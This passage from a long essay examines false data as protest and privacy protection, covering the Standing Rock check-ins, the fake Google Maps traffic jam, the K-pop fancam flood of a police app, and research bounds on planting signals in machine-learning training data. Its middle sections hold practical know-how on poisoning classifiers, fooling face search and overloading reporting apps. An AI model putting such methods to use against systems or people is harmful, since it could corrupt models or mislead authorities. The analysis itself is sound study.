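The check-ins probably did not confuse the police, who had better ways of finding out who was at the protest camps. Their one strength as decoys was that they came from real people's accounts, so the police couldn't learn to spot them by running the tool themselves, as a search engine can with TrackMeNot. But a real account also has a history, which often shows that its owner was somewhere else.

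### The post and the count

The Dakota Access pipeline was to cross the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared for its water and burial grounds, and by the autumn of 2016 thousands of people had camped near the route to stop construction. On 27 October police arrested about 140 of them.

Three days later, on a Sunday, a post began to spread on Facebook. Its anonymous author claimed that the Morton County Sheriff's Department was using check-ins to find out who was at the camps, and called on "EVERYONE to check-in at Standing Rock, ND to overwhelm and confuse them". The earliest public copy came from a user in North Carolina, according to BBC's *What is Standing Rock and why are 1.4m 'checking in' there?*

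The fact-checking website Snopes printed a version of the message with five instructions. People were to make the check-in public and explain it in a separate post that only their friends could see. They were not to explain anything under the check-in itself, but to reply privately to friends who wrote "stay safe!" They were to pass the message on by copying the text, because a public explanation would give the trick away. They were also to use another name for the place in the explanation, so that police searching for "Standing Rock" wouldn't find it. Later copies suggested "Randing Stock".

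Check-ins on the reservation's page rose from 140,000 to more than 870,000 by Monday afternoon, and then passed 1.5 million, according to NPR (2016), which took the first two figures from the Guardian. Even the starting figure was far higher than the number of people at the camps, which a later investigation by The Intercept put at roughly 10,000 at their height, so some of those 140,000 check-ins must have been old or remote. A reporter at the protests said that people had been using the tactic for over a week, according to Mother Jones' *No, Checking In at the Standing Rock Pipeline Protests on Facebook* (2016).

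### The denial

The sheriff's department denied that it tracked check-ins at the camp or anywhere else, according to NPR. Its spokeswoman, Donnell Preskey, called the story "the new rumor of the day" in Route Fifty's *Morton County, N.D.’s Reaction to the Standing Rock Check-in Push* (2016). An officer told Snopes that check-ins had no intelligence value.

A representative of the Sacred Stone Camp, one of several at the site, told Snopes that the call had not come from the camp's Facebook page. The camp supported the tactic as an expression of solidarity and had "no doubt" that police combed social media for incriminating material. Snopes rated the original claim "unproven". The Mother Jones reporter had heard protesters talk about tracking through check-ins but had met nobody who had been tracked that way.

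The denial covers only one department and one kind of data. The Christian Science Monitor's *Standing Rock 'check in' marks turning point for activists* calls it carefully worded and suggests that the department might have left the monitoring to a contractor. There is no evidence that it did, but the protesters were being monitored on social media. Documents published by The Intercept (2017) show that a group of federal, state and local officers collected information about them from social media in real time. TigerSwan, a security firm working for the pipeline company, did the same and passed intelligence to the police. The firm boasted in a report of 10 October 2016 of a technique for finding protesters' hidden Facebook profiles and groups.

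The viral post was therefore probably wrong about check-ins but right that the authorities were watching protesters on Facebook. If nobody was using the check-ins to track protesters, a million false ones could not have confused the police.

### Searching by place

False check-ins would do the most damage to software that searches social media by location. The best-known example in 2016 was Geofeedia, a Chicago company that claimed 500 police and public safety clients. Anderson (2016), in *APD’s Social Media Monitoring Efforts Face Crackdowns*, describes a Geofeedia manual that police in Austin, Texas, had to release. An officer draws a circle or another shape on a map, and the software isolates posts from that area. The officer then filters them by keyword, records the results and sets up email alerts for new matches.

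Searching by place also finds people who never mention the protest. Snap Trends, a competitor, told the Austin police that an area search would find people they "weren't aware of in advance". Once the police had a name, the software could retrieve the person's earlier posts and collect new ones. A false check-in can therefore add a stranger to the results, but it also lets the police find and read that person's earlier posts.

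Geofeedia lost access to Facebook data before the check-ins began. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), obtained records showing that Facebook had given the company a ranked feed of public posts that mentioned a chosen topic, such as a place. Cagle reports that Facebook ended this access on 19 September 2016, six weeks before the viral post. Instagram cut the company off the same day, but Twitter still let it search public tweets when Cagle published his findings that October. An Austin police sergeant told Anderson in November that such tools "aren't as robust as they used to be".

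It is not known whether the police at Standing Rock used Geofeedia. North Dakota's IT department listed it as a social media tool on its website, according to Splinter's *Standing Rock protesters are creating social media noise to confuse police*. On 5 October, the journalist Christopher Thomas requested the state emergency services department's records on such software. The department refused, citing trade secrets, computer security and public safety, according to the correspondence in *North Dakota Department of Emergency Services Social Media Surveillance* (Thomas, 2016). The refusal doesn't prove that the department had the software, but outsiders could not check.

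The platforms' restrictions did not end this kind of monitoring. ACLU of California's *Facebook and Instagram Publicly Prohibit Surveillance of Users Following Coalition Demands* reports that the two platforms later publicly banned the use of their data for surveillance. But New York Focus' *The State Police Are Watching Your Social Media* (2023) found that New York's state police had bought monitoring programs that had broken the platforms' rules.

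### Phones, aircraft and informants

False check-ins don't affect the phone location data that a cell-site simulator collects. The device poses as a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity. A supporter who checks in from Ohio doesn't add a phone in North Dakota for it to detect.

Protesters' phone batteries drained quickly and their calls failed, so they suspected that the police were using these devices. Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that weak rural signals can cause the same problems. It also found that at least three of the states that sent help to North Dakota owned such equipment. A state spokeswoman, Cecily Fong, wrote in an email answering a records request that no agency responding to the protests was using the technology (Fong, 2016). Thirteen of the 15 state and local agencies that answered EFF also denied having any record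 of its use. The other two, Morton County and the state highway patrol, were the most visible agencies at the protests, and they refused to release their records.

The evidence for surveillance on the ground is much stronger. According to Grist, which obtained officials' sworn testimony from a later lawsuit, the FBI had up to 10 informants in the camps. Its agents also visited in outdoor clothing and chatted with anyone they met. The Bureau of Indian Affairs had undercover officers at a casino where many protesters rented rooms. A border agency drone flew over the area for nearly 281 hours in six months. Just Security reports that police also used helicopters and filmed number plates at checkpoints. According to The Intercept (2020), a private infiltrator was due to start work in North Dakota the weekend before the presidential election, less than a week after the check-ins began.

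| What police could use | Effect of a check-in from far away |
|---|---|
| The number of check-ins | Makes it useless as a count of protesters |
| A search for posts by place | Adds false results, which police can try to filter out |
| Known protesters' pages and live video | None |
| Phone location | None |
| Drone, helicopters and number plates | None |
| Informants and plainclothes agents | None |

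Live video was particularly useful to the police. On the night of 20 November, three weeks after the check-ins, police sprayed protesters on a bridge with water in freezing weather while officials from several agencies followed events online. "Everyone watch a different live feed," a Bismarck police officer wrote to the others, in an email obtained by The Intercept. The officers only had to know which accounts were streaming from the bridge, because the video showed that the people streaming were there.

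### Filtering out the false check-ins

Even if the police had relied on check-ins, they could have removed many of the false ones. Without that filtering, if 5,000 of 1.5 million check-ins came from people at the camps, an officer who picked one at random would have a one in 300 chance of finding a protester.

The police could first exclude people whose profiles give a home town far from the Dakotas and who haven't mentioned a journey. If this removed 95 percent of the 1,495,000 false check-ins, 74,750 would remain. The police could then read those accounts' earlier posts from the same week, which might show someone at work in another state. If only 2 percent of the 74,750 passed this check, 1,495 would be left, and the two checks together would have removed 99.9 percent of the false check-ins.

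If $r$ is the number of real check-ins, $k$ the share of them that the filter keeps, $f$ the number of false ones and $m$ the share of those that it misses, the share of the final list that is correct is

$$\frac{r\,k}{r\,k+f\,m}=\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+1{,}495}\approx 77\%.$$

This assumes that the filter keeps every real protester ($k=1$), which favors the police. Many of the people at the camps had come from other states, and some of them wouldn't have posted about the journey. The last column below shows the results if the filter wrongly drops half of the real protesters.

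| False check-ins removed | False ones left | Share correct, all protesters kept | Share correct, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14,950 | 25% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1,495 | 77% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 150 | 97% | 94% |

The result depends heavily on how many false check-ins get through. The 99.9 percent figure also holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If people pass the first check because their profiles are private, the police can't read their earlier posts either, so the second check removes hardly any of them. Nearly all of the 74,750 would then stay on the list, and only about 6 percent of the list would be correct. Supporters with private profiles, who made only the check-in public, would therefore have been the best decoys.

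Baik (2020), in *The Geotagging Counterpublic*, studied 80 public check-in posts and their comments, and found that many people had left their explanations public. Some had checked in at Standing Rock, New Mexico, by mistake, and a search limited to the Dakotas would miss those posts. Many had pasted the viral text into the check-in, so searching for one sentence from it would find those posts. Writing "Randing Stock" didn't protect people either, because news sites had published the instructions while people were still checking in.

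The tactic could have taken up a lot of police time if officers had checked accounts by hand. At a minute per account, 1.5 million check-ins would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one officer. The 6,495 accounts left after the filter would take 108 hours, less than three weeks. But the filter requires software that can read a million profiles, and Facebook was trying to deny companies like Geofeedia that kind of access.

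The police would also have had other lists to compare with the check-ins, such as number plates filmed at the checkpoints. Anyone on both lists had very probably been there. The check-ins would add little for people the police already knew, and TigerSwan's reports named dozens of pipeline opponents.

Snopes writer Kim LaCapria told Mother Jones that if police had been arresting people because of check-ins, the obvious answer would have been for nobody to check in. Not checking in would protect a protester better than any number of decoys, but protesters would lose a way to tell friends and supporters where they were. It would also do nothing for people who had already checked in, while decoys could give them some cover.

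False check-ins might also have misled careless analysts. The Intercept reports that TigerSwan's analysts guessed that shell necklaces marked members of one protest group who had been arrested, when according to a member they were gifts. But confusing such a firm could also backfire. TigerSwan saw a benefit concert as a possible threat because it would attract outsiders, so it might have treated a million check-ins as a reason for more security, though nothing in The Intercept's account of the reports shows that it did.

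### Attention and solidarity

Baik found that people checked in to express solidarity as well as to hide the protesters from the police. Some joined in even though they thought the police weren't looking at check-ins or that the tactic wouldn't work. In the comments, users explained to one another how to check in and how to set a post's privacy, and some shared links for donations.

Baik calls the participants a "geotagging counterpublic", meaning a group that uses false locations to make a political argument outside the usual channels. Others had done something similar, such as the Twitter users who set their location to Tehran during the 2009 protests. She argues that the exchanges improved people's understanding of location data. Her sample can show why people took part, but not how common each reason was, and she doesn't claim otherwise. It includes only public posts that she found through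 Facebook's search, which ranks results in ways outsiders can't inspect. People who followed the instructions and explained their check-ins only to friends would have been harder to study.

The case for the check-ins as publicity is stronger than the case for them as protection. A media scholar argues in *What can the mass ‘check-in’ at Standing Rock tell us* (The Conversation) that the mainstream press had largely ignored the protest before the check-ins. Facebook showed each check-in to the user's friends, many of whom wondered why so many people they knew were in North Dakota. News organisations then had to explain the check-ins. Sacred Stone also credited them with bringing media attention, according to Carleton University.

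The check-ins came only days after the mass arrests and reports of pepper spray, so it is hard to tell how much of the coverage was due to them. Some of the stories were about whether the check-ins worked. But people at the camps welcomed them. Dallas Goldtooth, an organiser with the Indigenous Environmental Network, didn't think they were a "huge gamechanger", because he believed the police were already watching from aircraft, reading text messages and using undercover officers. Funes (2016) reports in *ICYMI* that he still encouraged people to check in, to show the police that the protesters belonged to a global movement.

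The protesters also wanted other kinds of help. The main camp told the Associated Press that it welcomed the publicity but urged people to take "physical action", according to Sentinel Colorado. Sacred Stone asked supporters to press their banks to withdraw from the project and their local police to leave it. It also needed money for legal costs. Snopes worried that a check-in might replace such help. Nobody has measured whether it did, but at least some of the posts in Baik's sample included a link to the legal fund.

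### Crowding out the protesters' own posts

False check-ins can make it harder to find real news from a place. Route Fifty reported that tens of thousands of new check-ins flooded the Standing Rock pages on the first day. In the invented example, only one check-in in 300 comes from someone at the camps. A relative looking for news, or a volunteer trying to learn what supplies the camps needed, would have to scroll through hundreds of copies of the same message. They would have more trouble than the police because they have no software to filter the results.

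This mattered at Standing Rock because the camps relied on Facebook. Funes notes that people at Sacred Stone had supplied most of the information about the pipeline protests through Facebook. Snopes said the check-ins might hinder the organisers as well as the police.

The harm was probably limited, because anyone who followed a camp's page or a known protester could still read their posts. People who didn't know whom to follow and searched by place were the most likely to miss something. The camps didn't mention the problem in their public statements, and Sacred Stone's support for the tactic suggests that its messages were still getting through. The danger would be greater in an emergency, when there is no established page and people search by place to find out which roads are open or where someone needs help.

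The check-ins also left a public record of who supported the protest. In 2017 the sheriff's department in Whatcom County, Washington, obtained a warrant to search the Facebook page of a local group opposed to the pipeline. According to the ACLU, the warrant could have covered private messages from people who had merely interacted with the page during a 12-day period. The prosecutor withdrew it after the ACLU challenged it in court, but Last Real Indians' *Warrant Granted Against NoDAPL Water Protector Facebook Page is Anti-Indigenous* (2017) reports that a judge granted another that August. That case concerned a group's page rather than the check-ins, but it shows that police were interested in people who supported the protest from a distance. If the police failed to filter out a remote supporter's false check-in, that person would end up on a list of suspected protesters.

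## How many people must take part for false data to matter?

The number of people needed depends mainly on how much real data the tracker has about the same thing. One artist with 99 phones made Google Maps show a false traffic jam, which worked because almost nobody else was using the street. More than a million people checked in at Standing Rock, but they probably didn't confuse the police, who had other ways to see who was there.

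### Phones in a handcart

Google Maps estimates congestion from the locations of phones on the road. In early 2020, the assistant of the German artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart holding 99 second-hand smartphones along a quiet Berlin street (Technology Decisions, *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*, 2020). The street turned from green to red on the map, which steers drivers onto other routes (Japan Media Arts Festival, *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*).

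Google's software treated each phone as a separate driver. Weckert had made this more likely by giving every phone its own SIM card and running Maps navigation on it, according to Android Authority's report on an interview he gave. The false jam disappeared from Maps if the cart stopped or if even one vehicle passed at normal speed.

One real driver outweighed 99 false ones, so Google can't simply be going by what most phones report. A crowd on the pavement or a bus at a stop also puts many slow phones on a street, which may be why the software gives more weight to phones that are moving freely. Weckert showed that 99 phones were enough on an empty street, but not that he needed that many or that any number would work on a busy one.

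Google replied publicly with a joke about "car or cart or camel" and said it loved creative uses of its maps. It never contacted Weckert directly, according to Android Authority.

### Police officers on Waze

Waze, a navigation app that Google also owns, shows drivers where others have seen police. Drivers can report a sighting with a few taps or a spoken sentence, according to Waze's *Report police sightings*. Here the police are the ones being watched. In early 2015, a Miami television station reported that hundreds of officers had downloaded the app to fill it with false sightings.

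The evidence that they did so is thin. Naked Security's *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* quotes a denial from the city's police department, and Waze said the number of police alerts in Miami was normal. The station's reporter later said his source was an official of a police union, which had told officers to download the app. It remained unclear whether the union had also told them to enter false reports.

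Waze told the technology site CNET that such a campaign would fail. Drivers who pass the spot confirm or reject each report, and Waze gives more weight to reports from heavy users and closes accounts that repeatedly send false ones. A few hundred officers spread across Miami would therefore have had to outvote the passing drivers at every location they chose, and on a busy road a false sighting might last only until the next few cars had passed.

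The same voting system may be easier to abuse when the aim is to remove true reports. An officer parked at the roadside can say that no police are there, and on a quiet road there may be no other drivers to disagree. In 2014 a user asked Waze to stop stationary vehicles from removing police reports, according to the car magazine Motor1, which later covered a case of an officer changing a warning. One person may be enough to remove a report, just as one car was enough to clear Weckert's jam.

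### Fan videos for the Dallas police

On 31 May 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the Dallas police asked the public to send videos of illegal activity through iWatch Dallas, an app that allowed anonymous submissions. Fans of Korean pop music instead sent "fancams", short clips of one band member performing. They wanted to distract the police from arresting protesters, according to the Dallas Observer's *K-Pop Fans Flood Dallas PD’s App to Help Protect BLM Protesters*.

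One call to send as many fancams as possible went out at 6:38 that evening. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reports that by 7:26 the police had announced the app was down because of "technical difficulties". HuffPost found it still down the next afternoon. Fortune (2020) lists the episode among examples of the fans' online power, but neither HuffPost nor the Fort Worth Star-Telegram could establish that the videos had caused the failure. The app didn't let users see other people's tips, so outsiders couldn't count the fancams that arrived.

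The police had asked for uploads from anybody and had no honest reports of the same events to compare them with. The false videos also didn't have to fool anyone, because rejecting them takes time. At five seconds each, an officer would need about 14 hours to reject 10,000 dance clips. A flood like this uses up the operator's staff time or server capacity, and it stops working when the operator adds a filter or a login. Participants may also have been less anonymous than they seemed. The person who had posted the 6:38 call later warned that the app's permissions and tracking data might identify them.

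### A lower bound on success

None of these cases gives a general rule. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, derived one for when a firm trains a model on people's data. Suppose a freelancing website uses a model to label each résumé with a skill. A group of users agrees to add an unusual symbol to their résumés and list themselves as web developers, so that the model will learn to give that label to any résumé containing the symbol. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

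Let $\alpha$ be the share of users who take part, and let $S(\alpha)$ be the group's success, meaning the share of all résumés that the model would label "web developer" once somebody added the symbol. Then

$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi.$$

The parameter $\xi$ is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal, so a smaller $\xi$ means a rarer signal. $\Delta$ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). $\epsilon$ measures how far the learner is from optimal. When $\epsilon$ is 0, the model always chooses the most likely label given the data. A larger $\epsilon$ allows it to act as if the label probabilities were off by up to that amount, and 0.5 would cover any model.

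If 1 percent of people in a dataset of a million résumés take part, the group contributes 10,000 résumés with the symbol. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand already has the symbol, outsiders contribute another 990. For an optimal model and the worst case for the group, $\Delta=1$, the bound uses the ratio of these two numbers, $990/10{,}000 = 0.099$, and guarantees a success rate of at least 90 percent. The remaining résumés, roughly 989,000, don't affect the bound because they don't have the symbol.

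| Share taking part | Ordinary résumés with the symbol | Distance from optimal ($\epsilon$) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0 | 91% |

A better model is easier to influence, because it picks up rare patterns more reliably. If a symbol appears in only one ordinary résumé in 100,000, about 100 people in a million are enough for a 90 percent guarantee.

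Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. The symbol was a small dash after every 20 words. When participants changed both the text and the label, they consistently succeeded with less than 0.5 percent of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the people who already had the target skill, or 1 to 5 percent of all users. Even then, the model added the skill to its list but didn't reliably rank it first.

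These small numbers are enough only if the firm learns from everything it receives. The planted symbol works because it is rare, but its rarity also makes it easy to find and delete. A group that wants to teach a model something needs false data that stands out, unlike TrackMeNot's false searches, which have to blend in with real ones.

### Hiding takes more people than planting

Privacy tools usually aim to stop a model from using some information. Hardt and colleagues cover this too, as "erasing a signal". The group wants the model to give the same answer whether or not it sees, say, a sensitive detail about a person. Each member therefore supplies the label that would be most likely without that detail. For an optimal model, the bound is

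$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is how much the detail changes the probabilities of the labels on average. If it hardly matters ($\tau=0.01$), a 90 percent guarantee takes 17 percent of all users. If it matters more ($\tau=0.1$), it takes 67 percent. The honest data about a common trait come from everyone who has it, so the group has to compete with all of them. These are shares that guarantee success, and fewer people might do in practice, but the gap between 17 percent and a hundredth of a percent is large.

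Getting people to join is another problem. In a simple economic model by Hardt and colleagues, a self-interested person joins only if members gain enough more than outsiders to cover the cost of taking part. If that cost is a tenth of the benefit of complete success, and outsiders receive 80 percent of what members receive, joining is worthwhile once the group has reached half of complete success. At the same cost, joining is never worthwhile if outsiders receive 95 percent. AdNauseam's false clicks are meant to benefit everyone, so in this model hardly anyone has a selfish reason to make them.

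### Mistakes, rival groups and defences

Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone follows the instructions exactly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong symbol or put it in the wrong place. In some cases success fell from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. A group made up of 0.25 percent of users, with 10 percent of its members making mistakes, did better than a group of 0.5 percent with 40 percent making mistakes.

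Other groups can also reduce a group's chance of success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups each succeeded almost every time when acting alone, but their success rates fell to nearly 25 percent when both acted at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to such cases by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the rival groups and with how often their altered data match the first group's signal. In the example with 1 percent taking part, suppose a rival group of 2 percent wants a different label and a quarter of its résumés happen to contain the same symbol. The guarantee then falls from 90 to about 40 percent. There is no penalty if both groups want the same label.

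Groups also need to know whether they are large enough before they act. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a guarantee that members can compute from their own pooled data. It depends on the number of members as well as their share of users, because a larger group can estimate more accurately. A large platform may therefore be more vulnerable than a small one to the same percentage of users. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) does the same for several groups. In one test with a single group, the guarantee was zero below 6 percent of users and reached its maximum by 16 percent. Both figures are far above the 0.5 percent that worked in the résumé experiment, so a group that waits for a guarantee may wait much longer than necessary.

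A firm can make itself harder to influence by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on résumés, two collections of images and bank marketing data. Under stricter privacy settings, a larger group was needed to influence the model, but the model was also less accurate. They conclude that a firm couldn't block a sizeable group this way without making its model uncompetitive. They found no evidence that any firm uses privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, though they warn that one could.

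### Shielding one another in a face search

FoggySight applies the same idea of outnumbering honest data to facial lookup, for people whose unaltered photos are already in the gallery. Volunteers, called protectors, alter their own photos so that the embeddings land close to those of the person they want to protect. A search for that person then returns the protectors' photos first. The Sybil images proposed in the Fawkes paper work in a similar way, but FoggySight's altered photos come from many real people.

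A modest number of decoy photos would be enough if the alterations worked perfectly, but a decoy rarely lands exactly where its maker wants. If Alice's clean photo is at (0,0) and the camera's picture is at (0.5,0), a decoy at (0.2,0) ranks ahead of her clean photo, as Carol's did, but one at (−0.2,0) ranks behind it and has no effect. Protectors can't know where the next picture will land, so they need decoys on all sides of her clean photo.

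In 2020 Evtimov and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 19 people with 50 clean photos each. When all the protectors aimed at the same photo of the protected person, the closest match was still that person 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent when each aimed at a randomly chosen photo. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings needed the fewest decoy photos to take effect, so they used that method to test how many were necessary.

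| Protectors' knowledge of the tracker's extractor | Decoy photos per clean photo | Result | If Alice has 20 clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have it | 2 to 4 | Useful protection | 40 to 80 |
| They have a similar one | At least 5 | Alice is the closest match less than half the time | At least 100 |
| None (Microsoft Azure) | 36, with much larger changes to the photos | Azure identifies her less than 10% of the time | 720 |

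The scheme works best when many people protect a few. If 72 friends each posted ten altered photos as decoys, they could protect Alice from Azure. But if a million people with 20 clean photos each all wanted protection, they would need 720 million decoys, or 720 per participant.

The protectors also have to spread the work evenly. If one person supplies most of the decoy photos for Alice, a search for her returns mainly that person, who may then face the consequences meant for her. To make these decoys, protectors need Alice's photos or embeddings, and an embedding can reveal what a face looks like.

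Evtimov and colleagues say that FoggySight creates plausible deniability but is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found. When protectors aimed at random photos of a person, a search that returned 100 results always included that person. As with Sybil images, an investigator can then pick out the right face by eye. The later experiments on Fawkes and LowKey suggest that a new extractor may also match the volunteers' photos to the volunteers themselves, which would make all 720 useless at once.

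### One person adding noise to a location

A person can hide her location from an app without anyone else's help, for example by sending dummy positions along with the real one. If Alice's phone asks for nearby pharmacies at five places, and all five are equally believable, the app has a one in five chance of picking the right one. If two are in the middle of a lake and another is 30 kilometres from where she was a minute ago, the app can rule those out, and the chance rises to one in two.

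Geo-indistinguishability replaces the real position with a single random one nearby, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $M(x)$ be the position that the phone reports when it is really at $x$. As *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) sets out, the method $M$ has this property if, for any two places $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible reports,

$$\Pr(M(x)\in S)\ \le\ e^{\kappa\, d(x,x')}\cdot\Pr(M(x')\in S).$$

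Here $d$ is the distance between the two places, and smaller values of $\kappa$ (usually written $\epsilon$) give more privacy. Places close together produce nearly the same reports, so a tracker can't tell them apart, but it can still tell one town from another. *Location Privacy in Conservation* (2019) describes this as a certain level of privacy within a chosen radius.

To meet the definition, the phone draws its report $z$ from a bell-like cloud around the true position, with density

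$$\frac{\kappa^2}{2\pi}\,e^{-\kappa\, d(x,z)}.$$

Suppose Alice is at a clinic, there is a café 200 metres away, and she wants no report to be more than four times as likely from one as from the other. Then $\kappa=\ln 4/200$, or about 0.007 per metre, and the reported position is on average $2/\kappa$, or 289 metres, from the true one. If the tracker thought the clinic and the café equally likely beforehand, it can be at most 80 percent sure afterwards that she is at the clinic, whatever method it uses. That is a firmer guarantee than any decoy tool in the earlier sections can provide, but it still allows the tracker to be fairly sure where she is.

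The guarantee weakens with every report. Two reports from the clinic can raise the tracker's confidence to 94 percent, and five can raise it to 99.9 percent. After 100 reports from Alice's home, their average would typically be about 35 metres from her door. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012), which introduced the method, shows how privacy degrades as the record of a person's positions gets longer. The phone can reuse its first false report whenever she is at home, but it then has to recognise the places she visits often. The noise also affects only what the app receives, so her mobile network still knows which masts her phone is using.

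Individual noise works without other participants because it only hides one person's exact position from the tracker. It can't make a street look busy or a protest look larger.

### When false data works

A tracker with a second source of data can disregard false data, however many people supply it. One moving car was enough to defeat Weckert's 99 phones, and a million more phones would presumably have failed too if Google trusted the car's data. A face search company that uses only photos from before 2020 can ignore every decoy photo posted since. Organisers therefore have to find out what other data the tracker has before they decide how many people to recruit. The Dallas police app was unusually vulnerable to false data because the police were asking for videos they didn't have.

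Checks on who submits data make it harder to add each participant. Google's software accepted a phone with a SIM card as a driver, so Weckert could simulate a crowd with second-hand phones. If Waze counted a long-standing user's report as much as those of ten new accounts, 300 officers who had just signed up would have the influence of 30 regular drivers. Anonymous uploads, as in Dallas, leave the operator most vulnerable because it can't identify newcomers and give their reports less weight.

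Once a campaign gets past both obstacles, the number it needs depends on how many honest reports there are about the same street, symbol or face. Around a hundred can be enough where there are almost none. Where honest reports are plentiful, as with a common interest or a face with many clean photos, the campaign needs false reports from a large share of all users, or dozens for every real item.

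Thousands of strangers will act together only if the instructions are simple and public, so the tracker can read them too. Copying the instructions exactly helps a group plant a signal, as in the résumé experiments, but it exposes a group that is trying to hide, like the people who pasted the same text into their Standing Rock check-ins.

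## Who pays for the false data, and when is the deception justified?

False data often does the least harm to the trackers it is meant to frustrate. A false click on a shoe ad costs the shoe company money before it costs the ad network anything. A cloaked selfie can make a stranger the closest match for a street camera's picture. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation can harm people and propose a test for deciding when it is justified.

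### Advertisers and websites

Suppose a shoe shop pays an ad network $1 for each click on its ad, and one real click in 25 leads to a sale. Each sale then costs $25 in advertising. If a fifth of all clicks are false, the shop pays for 125 clicks to get 100 real ones, and each sale costs $31.25. The network collects $125 instead of $100, so the protest at first increases its revenue.

The shop can respond by bidding less. At 80 cents a click, it pays $100 for the same 125 clicks, which restores its cost of $25 a sale and the network's old income. A steady, known share of false clicks would therefore do little lasting harm to either. The damage comes from not knowing the share, because the shop may overpay for false clicks it misses or stop advertising because it suspects them. Howe and Nissenbaum call this mistrust perhaps the most compelling argument for clicking.

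Very few users could make a fifth of a website's ad clicks false. If an ordinary person clicks one ad in a thousand and AdNauseam clicks them all, one user clicks as often as a thousand other readers. A single user among 4,000 readers could then be enough, as long as the network counted every click. Advertisers who pay for views may lose money too, because AdNauseam downloads ads and then hides them.

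Websites whose readers use the extension would record more clicks and receive a larger share of the money, at the expense of other websites. The same websites also risk losing their advertising accounts if Google finds the clicks suspicious. Sean Blanchfield, whose company PageFair advised websites on ad blocking, predicted in 2014 that if AdNauseam became popular it would only destroy the businesses behind its users' favourite sites. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that their target is tracking without consent, and that ads chosen to suit the page instead of the reader can support free websites as they did in the past. That may be true in the long run, but a small website could still lose its advertising income in the meantime.

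One commenter on the Privacy Guides forum objects that companies like Google are at fault, not advertisers. Another replies that advertisers are part of the problem. That is fair to say of a large company that chooses to buy targeted ads, but less fair to say of a local shop with a small daily budget, whose ad disappears as soon as false clicks use up that money.

### Is it click fraud?

Ari Jacoby, who ran a bot-protection company, called AdNauseam "designed to defraud for sport". Whether its clicks are fraud depends on the definition. Howe and Nissenbaum consider one under which click fraud happens whenever a person or program imitates a legitimate user and clicks on an ad without any interest in what it links to. AdNauseam does this, but Howe and Nissenbaum reject the definition as too broad because it would oblige people to click only on ads that interest them. They add that a script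 somebody has freely chosen to run is acting as that person's agent.

The argument about agents shows who is responsible for the clicks, but it doesn't make them genuine. Nobody has a duty to be interested in an ad, but clicking one idly is different from clicking 200 a day to make the advertisers pay.

Howe and Nissenbaum think the journalist John Battelle comes closer to the usual meaning of click fraud. He describes website owners who use robots or low-paid workers to click on the ads on their own sites, so that the advertiser pays both the owners and Google. Profit is central to this account, and AdNauseam's users make none. Howe and Nissenbaum note that the intention to inflate earnings has been critical in the click-fraud cases that have reached court.

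The defence is sound about users' motives, but somebody does profit. In the 2021 billing test, the website earned about $100, and Google normally keeps a share of what the advertiser pays. The defence also doesn't fit users who click to send money to websites they like. Blanchfield's main complaint was that advertisers couldn't tell AdNauseam from deliberate fraud, and an advertiser who loses the same amount either way has little reason to care about the motive. Joe Marchese, an advertising executive at Fox, called the extension hostile to his industry but "extremely smart", and suggested that the industry use it to draw attention to fraud by middlemen.

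Criminal law treats profit differently in different places. The US wire-fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Officials had invented a traffic study as a pretext for closing bridge lanes and causing gridlock in a town whose mayor wouldn't support the governor's re-election. The Court threw out their convictions because they had wanted to punish the mayor, and the cost to the public was only a by-product. Somebody who runs AdNauseam as a protest could make a similar but weaker argument, since they intend to make advertisers pay. The argument would be weaker still for a reader who clicks to enrich a favourite website.

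England's Fraud Act 2006 is broader. It covers dishonest false representations intended to cause someone else a loss, even if the person making them gains nothing, and it includes representations made to a machine. An English user could not defend themselves by saying they made no profit, and would have to argue that the clicks weren't dishonest.

### False reports

The legal risk of sending false locations or videos depends mostly on who receives them. In Texas, for example, it is an offence to knowingly deceive a police officer about something material to a criminal investigation. The Standing Rock check-ins went to Facebook, not the sheriff. A clip of a Korean pop singer sent to the Dallas police app does reach the police, but it doesn't deceive anyone about a crime. An invented tip about a real offence would be much more dangerous for the sender and anyone it named.

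Overloading a police app on purpose carries a different risk, because US computer-crime law forbids intentionally impairing a computer system's availability. It would matter whether the fans meant to crash the Dallas app or only to give officers more videos to reject.

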